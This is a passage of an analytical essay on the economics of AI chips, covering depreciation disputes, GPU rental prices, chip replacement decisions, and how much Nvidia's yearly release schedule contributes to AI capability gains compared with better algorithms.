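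The best-known critic is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis. In late 2025 he called the longer assumed lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Critics note that companies have raised the assumed life of their servers from three or four years to five or six, and that nearly every change increased profits. The same companies were buying chips from Nvidia, which now promised better ones every year.

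*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the estimates reasonable. Companies can have different plans for the same chip, and one that sells its servers after three years should subtract the expected resale price before it spreads the cost. If a company overestimates how long its equipment will last, it takes a loss later. Amazon, for example, took a charge of about $920 million when it decided to retire some equipment early.

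Cooper is more concerned that US rules don't require companies to depreciate short-lived and long-lived parts separately. If half of an investment lasts four years and the other half twelve, a company using separate schedules records 16.7% of the total cost as depreciation in the first year, compared with 12.5% under a single eight-year schedule.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replies that a working chip does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. He suggests several other measures, including today's price for the same capability.

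That yardstick gives different results for different work. Zeoli puts the cost of an H100 in late 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. On a six-year depreciation schedule, its book value falls to $20,000 after three years. Based on Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for Rubin, matching an H100's computing power with Rubin would cost about $15,500 at 8 bits, so the book value would be almost a third too high. At 16 bits, it would cost about $34,000, and the book value would be too low.

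Zeoli objects to the timing of the depreciation charges more than to the six-year life. An H100 that entered service in 2023 and was rented out 70% of the time would have earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third. Zeoli expects it to earn about $12,000 a year after that. A fixed annual charge of $6,667 would equal 21% of the first year's earnings but 56% of the sixth year's.

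While purchases grow quickly, most chips are young and profitable, so this depreciation schedule makes the owner's results look better. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of earnings after running costs when the number of installed chips grows 50% a year, and 40% when the number stops growing. Slower buying would therefore reduce profit margins even if every chip lasted six years, and could make further purchases harder to finance.

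### What older chips rent for

Rental prices are a more direct test of whether old chips are still useful. The table combines H100 prices from Zeoli, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Market price |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term price |
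| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn price index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised prices |

The measures in the table differ too much to be read as a single series. But prices for one-year contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and Ornn's price rose 22% in the month to 7 September. 정 attributes that second rise to buyers who could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips and turned to the H100.

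Demand for the even older A100 has also grown. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by Ornn, which sells rental price data, found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March. The number on offer rose 13%, so customers were renting about 37% more A100s. The short-term rental price rose 20% over the same period, six years after Nvidia released the chip.

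In November Kress told investors that some customers had renewed multi-year Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney. She also said that B300 rental prices had risen more than 60% since launch and that cloud customers were using all their Nvidia chips at full capacity. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, because buyers will pay more, and lenders will lend more, for chips that keep bringing in revenue.

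Independent prices also show that rents have risen, but "up to twice" describes only the best cases. Ornn's price in September 2026 was close to $3.40, double the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, so a customer who first signed near the low point could well have paid twice as much on renewal. H100 rents were still less than half their summer 2023 level. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, but checking Kress's 60% figure would require a launch price measured the same way.

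Longer contracts give some indication of how long high rents may last. Ornn publishes estimated prices for terms of up to five years. From these it calculates the rent for the fourth and fifth years as a share of the current one-month price:

| Chip | Implied rent in years 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| A100 | 74% |
| H100 | 47% |
| H200 | 33% |
| B200 | 31% |
| B300 | 43% |

These analysts' estimates suggest that rents for Hopper and Blackwell chips will fall by more than half as newer chips arrive. The A100's rent has less room to fall because it has already dropped from $4.10 an hour at Amazon in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58.

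### When to replace a working chip

An owner with spare power should run an old chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run, even after a better chip comes out. Zeoli estimates that power and space for an A100 cost about $0.40 an hour, and the chip still earns roughly three times that.

An owner without spare power has to consider what a newer chip could earn from the same electricity. The next table shows Ornn's September rents divided by Epoch AI's estimates of power per GPU. It assumes that an H200 uses as much power as an H100, and a B200 as much as a GB200.

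| Chip | Rent per hour | Power per GPU | Revenue per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 1.45 kW | $2.26 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 1.45 kW | $3.14 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 2.09 kW | $3.23 |

Replacing H100s with B200s would raise a site's revenue by 43%, but replacing H200s would raise it by only 3%. The H200, a mid-cycle upgrade to the H100, rents for more because it has more memory, and it uses no more power. It may therefore stay in service longer than the H100.

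Higher revenue alone does not justify a replacement, because the owner has already paid for the old chips and has to buy the new ones. The new chip must cover its own cost and make up for the income that the owner gives up:

Rent needed = full hourly cost of the new chip + net rent of the old chips it displaces

A B200 uses as much power as 1.44 H100s. Each H100 rents for $3.28 an hour and costs $0.40 to run, so 1.44 of them earn about $4.14. SemiAnalysis' cost figures imply that a Blackwell GPU costs about $2.40 an hour to own and run, so a B200 that replaced those H100s would have to rent for about $6.50 to match their earnings. Its actual rent of $6.75 is barely enough. On unused power, the same B200 would earn about $4.35 an hour after all costs, so while new chips are scarce, an owner earns more by installing them in new sites first and leaving the H100s running.

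Rubin has a better chance of replacing H100s. One Rubin GPU uses about as much power as 2.3 H100s and costs $3.57 an hour, so it would need to rent for roughly $10.30 an hour to justify replacing them. The B300 rented for slightly more than that in late November, though it has less than a third of Rubin's 8-bit speed. An owner with Rubin chips but no spare power would therefore probably gain from the swap, unless new cooling or the weeks out of service cost too much.

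Even then, the old chips may not leave the world's stock, because the owner can sell them or move them to a site with spare power. They count as retirements in the stock equation only when no one can run them at a profit.

The A100's record contradicts the claim that AI chips last only three years, but it comes from a period when demand exceeded supply. If growth in demand slowed, rental prices would probably fall and owners would switch off old chips earlier. Chips could then have shorter lives just as retirements began to matter more for the total stock. The chips Nvidia has released since moving to a yearly schedule are too new to show whether they will last as long as the A100.

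## Whether chip releases drive AI capabilities

New chips contribute to AI progress by giving developers more compute to train larger models, do more reinforcement learning and experiments, or run finished models longer on each task. But progress sped up in early 2024, before Blackwell shipped in volume, and better methods have probably contributed about as much as additional compute. At recent rates, the extra compute buyers gain from a yearly schedule is equivalent to only a few weeks of progress.

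### How long a new chip takes to improve a model

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as coding problems and learns from the scores it receives. Developers then test the model before release.

New chips take a long time to lead to a better model through a larger pretraining run, because the developer needs many chips working together before the run can start. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it took about three months to put delivered hardware into service, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Pretraining then takes weeks or months, and RL and testing add more time.

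Reinforcement learning (RL) can begin with a model that has already finished pretraining, so new chips improve models sooner through RL than through pretraining a new model. Much of RL is inference, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Chips with more memory and faster links therefore help with RL as well as with serving users.

The table gives rough lags, counted from delivery of the chips.

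| Use of new chips | Steps after delivery | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | Installation, pretraining, RL, testing | Six months to more than a year |
| More RL | Installation, RL on an existing model, testing | A few months |
| More experiments | Installation, experiments, then a new model that uses the results | Six months to several years |
| Longer reasoning and agents | Installation | Weeks |

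Developers rarely disclose which chips they used to train a model, but a few cases are known. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s and released it in July 2024, about 21 months after the first H100s shipped. OpenAI reported that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex on GB200 racks and released the model in February 2026, about 14 months after the first racks shipped. Blackwell chips took about a year from their first shipments to make up most of OpenAI's computing power. New architectures arrive about 21 months apart, so a model trained on one generation may reach users only shortly before the next generation ships.

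AI models can also drive demand for chips. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before Nvidia had shipped any H100s, and the model's success helped set off the rush to buy H100s in 2023.

### Capabilities sped up before Blackwell

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it:

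Score of a model on a benchmark = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula includes neither dates nor compute, so it assumes no trend over time.

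They then fitted two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models and estimated from the data when the slope changed. In the best fit, it changed in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast.

This result alone is only moderately strong. The increase falls just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues used to detect an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method gave a false positive in 38% of cases on average.

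Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), supports the finding with a different method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, including ECI, the best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. These three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL works well because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

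The researchers also checked whether more frequent model releases had produced the result. Many small releases can make progress look faster in a model-by-model analysis, so they repeated the test with daily values interpolated between releases and reached the same conclusion.

Blackwell cannot have caused a change in April 2024, because its first quarter of volume shipments ended in January 2025. The H200 also went on sale too late to have trained the models of early 2024. Growth in compute overall could still be a cause. The compute Nvidia sold grew about sixfold in 2023, and with a lag of several months to two years, many of the H100s sold that year would have produced better models in 2024 and 2025.

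Epoch AI attributes the faster progress to the rise of reasoning models, although the first of them, OpenAI's o1, came out a few months after the estimated break. This explanation also involves compute, because developers expanded RL and gave models more inference compute at about the same time as they taught them to write out their reasoning. The study cannot separate the effects of these three changes. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) likewise attributes the faster progress to methods that use more compute per task to get better answers. Some recent models keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training, so cheaper inference can raise their performance without new training.

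The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with a score of 166. By November, Epoch AI put its score at 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Nvidia's Rubin chips can hardly explain these records, because Nvidia recorded its first large Rubin revenue only in the quarter to October 2026. Anthropic also rents many chips designed by Google and Amazon, which don't follow Nvidia's release schedule.

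Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fits the arrival of Blackwell better. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's loss data, cites an analysis by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before. Blackwell had come to make up most of OpenAI's compute only shortly before that. This is the best match in timing between a new architecture and better models, but it is one case. OpenAI's total compute had also quadrupled in 2025, and its researchers may have improved their methods. ECI did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in loss did.

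### Kaplan's case for algorithms

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss figures in response to similar data from OpenAI. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025.

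IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the disclosure, backslashN (2026) says the 10²⁶ FLOPs limit covers RL as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that Anthropic said only "most" models fall under the limit, so its largest models may have used more. Anthropic has not said which models fall under it.

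The disclosure may also apply more to Anthropic than to the rest of the industry, since McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. Both executives were arguing that regulators should not rely on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the figures support that argument.

Kaplan separates pretraining from later training by comparing models with nearly the same loss. The table uses Anthropic's internal version of ECI, whose scores cannot be compared with Epoch AI's public ones. OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's either.

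| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Most of o3's advantage must therefore have come after pretraining.

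This comparison does not separate algorithms from compute, because RL and longer reasoning use compute too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates. A developer that moves compute from pretraining to RL may get a much better model from the same total compute, an improvement in method that still depends on having the compute.

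The count for a single training run can also leave out compute the developer used elsewhere. For example, if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's run may look unusually efficient. Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier without a training run above 10²⁶ operations, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL require so much of it.

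### How Ho and colleagues separate algorithms from compute

Ho and colleagues estimate a rate of algorithmic progress. They define it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, which they model as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of training operations, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If two models use the same methods but different amounts of compute, b is the same for both, so k can be calculated from the difference in their capabilities. The researchers found such models in three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168.

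With k known, they calculated b for each leading model and measured how fast it rose. They excluded models trained to imitate larger ones, whose own training compute understates the total. The value of b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly saving in compute:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Each year, developers therefore needed about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. The estimate depends heavily on which models are used to calculate k, as the table shows. The last column is the yearly gain from algorithms divided by the total yearly gain at the frontier, which is 0.55 units.

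| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly saving in compute | Algorithms' share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 units | 5 times | 55% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 units | 4 times | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 units | 20 times | 73% |

The full range for the saving across the three generations is a factor of 1 to 50 per year. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least because they could not explain why its k is so low.

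The average estimate leaves about 0.25 units a year attributable to compute. That would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, since e^(0.253 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 4.5. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, although data on closed models are scarce after early 2025. The reported growth is therefore consistent with algorithms and compute each accounting for about half of the progress.

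The same k gives a rough estimate of the value of better chips. The table assumes that a developer uses all the extra compute for training and doesn't change its methods.

| Source of extra compute | Increase | Gain in capability | Equivalent progress at 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain from yearly releases | 1.22 times | 0.03 units | About 3 weeks |
| Blackwell instead of the H100, for the same spending | 1.7 times | 0.09 units | About 2 months |
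| One year of growth at OpenAI | 4 times | 0.23 units | About 5 months |

Across the study's range of k, the gain from yearly releases would be worth two to four weeks. Even a new architecture adds much less to a leading developer's total compute than a year of growth does, because that growth comes mainly from buying or renting more chips.

These figures cover only the direct effect on training and leave out experiments. Ho and colleagues also assume in their model that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. They acknowledge that this may be wrong but had too little data to test it.

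### Better algorithms also need compute

Researchers need a lot of compute to test their ideas. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Counting only the operations in final training runs therefore leaves out most of the compute used to develop a better algorithm.

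Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research by Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labor, which includes work done by AI, makes progress 1.46 times as fast if compute stays the same and twice as fast if compute also doubles. METR had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more compute, and that counting this compute cuts AI's share to less than half.

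In an earlier note, METR (2026) similarly guessed that overall research would become twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Raising 3.5 to the power of 0.55 also gives almost exactly 2. But both figures are judgments about how research works, not controlled measurements.

In Greenblatt's model, the 22% gain from yearly releases would make software progress about 9% faster. If algorithms provide about half of all progress, overall progress would be about 5% faster, or two to three extra weeks of progress each year. This gain would accumulate, unlike the direct gain from a larger training run. But it would probably shrink over time, because the easiest improvements tend to come first.

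*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Others needed less, so a chip shortage would slow some kinds of research more than others.

Experiments also increasingly use inference. OpenAI's researchers roughly doubled their use of coding agents each month in 2026, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chips that run agents cheaply can therefore speed up research before anyone trains a new model on them.

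#### Algorithms that work better at scale

Some algorithms also need large training runs to show their full value. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. Developers took until 2022 to correct an error in how they divided compute between model size and training data, possibly because the error mattered little until runs became very large.

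Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how this can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient.

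The company could instead test the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. The rest of the 3.3-fold gain appeared only because the company also had more compute.

Davidson expects the error to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, because training runs grow little in that time. The error could be much larger in comparisons across several years. Algorithms and compute then multiply each other's effects, so how much credit each gets depends on which one the researcher changes first.

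### How developers get more compute than the world adds

Leading developers can increase their compute faster than chipmakers increase the world's supply, because they can take over a larger share of it. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks had these amounts at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
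| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide, if chips take one quarter to enter service after sale. On that estimate, the five used less than 40% of the total. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and other customers of cloud companies used much of the rest.

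OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A developer can also gain compute without anyone making a new chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 22% that a typical buyer gains from a yearly release schedule.

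This kind of growth has a limit. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, slightly more than its estimate for the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year, their share rises as follows:

| End of year | World's compute grows 3 times a year | World's compute grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% |
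| 2027 | 36% | 51% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% |
| 2029 | 63% | More than 100% (impossible) |
| 2030 | 84% | – |

The second growth column uses the recent rate for new capacity. At that rate, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world by mid-2029. In practice, they would have to slow down earlier because Google, Meta and other buyers also want the chips.

After that, the leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. Chip releases may therefore matter more to leading developers than they have so far, because a developer depends less on how much compute each new chip provides as long as it can outbid other users.

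### What a causal test would need

To measure the effects of compute and methods separately, a developer could train models with last year's and this year's methods, each on last year's and this year's compute budgets. Three comparisons would then be possible:

| Methods | Compute budget | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | Last year's and this year's | The gain from compute with old methods |
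| Last year's and this year's | Last year's | The gain from methods at the old scale |
| This year's | Last year's and this year's | The gain from compute with new methods |

The developer would have to test each model with the same amount of compute per task, or gains from longer reasoning could be mistaken for gains from better training. It would also have to count compute used for synthetic data and failed experiments. Davidson urges companies to publish such measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how developers allocate compute, which would provide some of these measurements.

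Such data is much needed. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. Uncertainty about how quickly algorithms become more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than any other input.

Such an experiment would show how compute affects AI capabilities, but not how the release schedule affects them. To study the schedule, researchers would need to compare, after a suitable lag, the models of developers who received the same chip at different times for reasons unrelated to their skill or wealth. This is difficult because Nvidia supplies customers who have a site and financing ready, so the first companies to receive a chip are also likely to be well prepared in other ways.

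A production delay would be hard to use as a test because its effect on capabilities would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models. In the earlier example with fixed spending, a six-month delay to a new architecture reduced new capacity by 18% in the first year. If a developer's training compute fell by the same percentage, the developer would lose about three weeks of progress, or less than one ECI point, based on Ho and colleagues' average k. By comparison, the record rose by five points from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2.

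Single jumps in capability are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's internal scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company estimated a 1.86-fold increase in the rate of progress if the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, but a 4.28-fold increase if it breaks at Opus 4.6. Todd lists possible causes of the jump in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, including an unusually large increase in training compute, better general skills as an agent, and more productive researchers. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a larger model. None of this shows whether newer chips made the larger model possible or Anthropic used more chips.

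Long-run correlations are also hard to interpret because better models bring in money for more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company signed several large deals for more compute in April. Chip performance, spending, research staff and capabilities have all grown since 2022. A chart of chip performance against ECI would therefore show a strong correlation even if the release dates of individual chips had no effect on progress.
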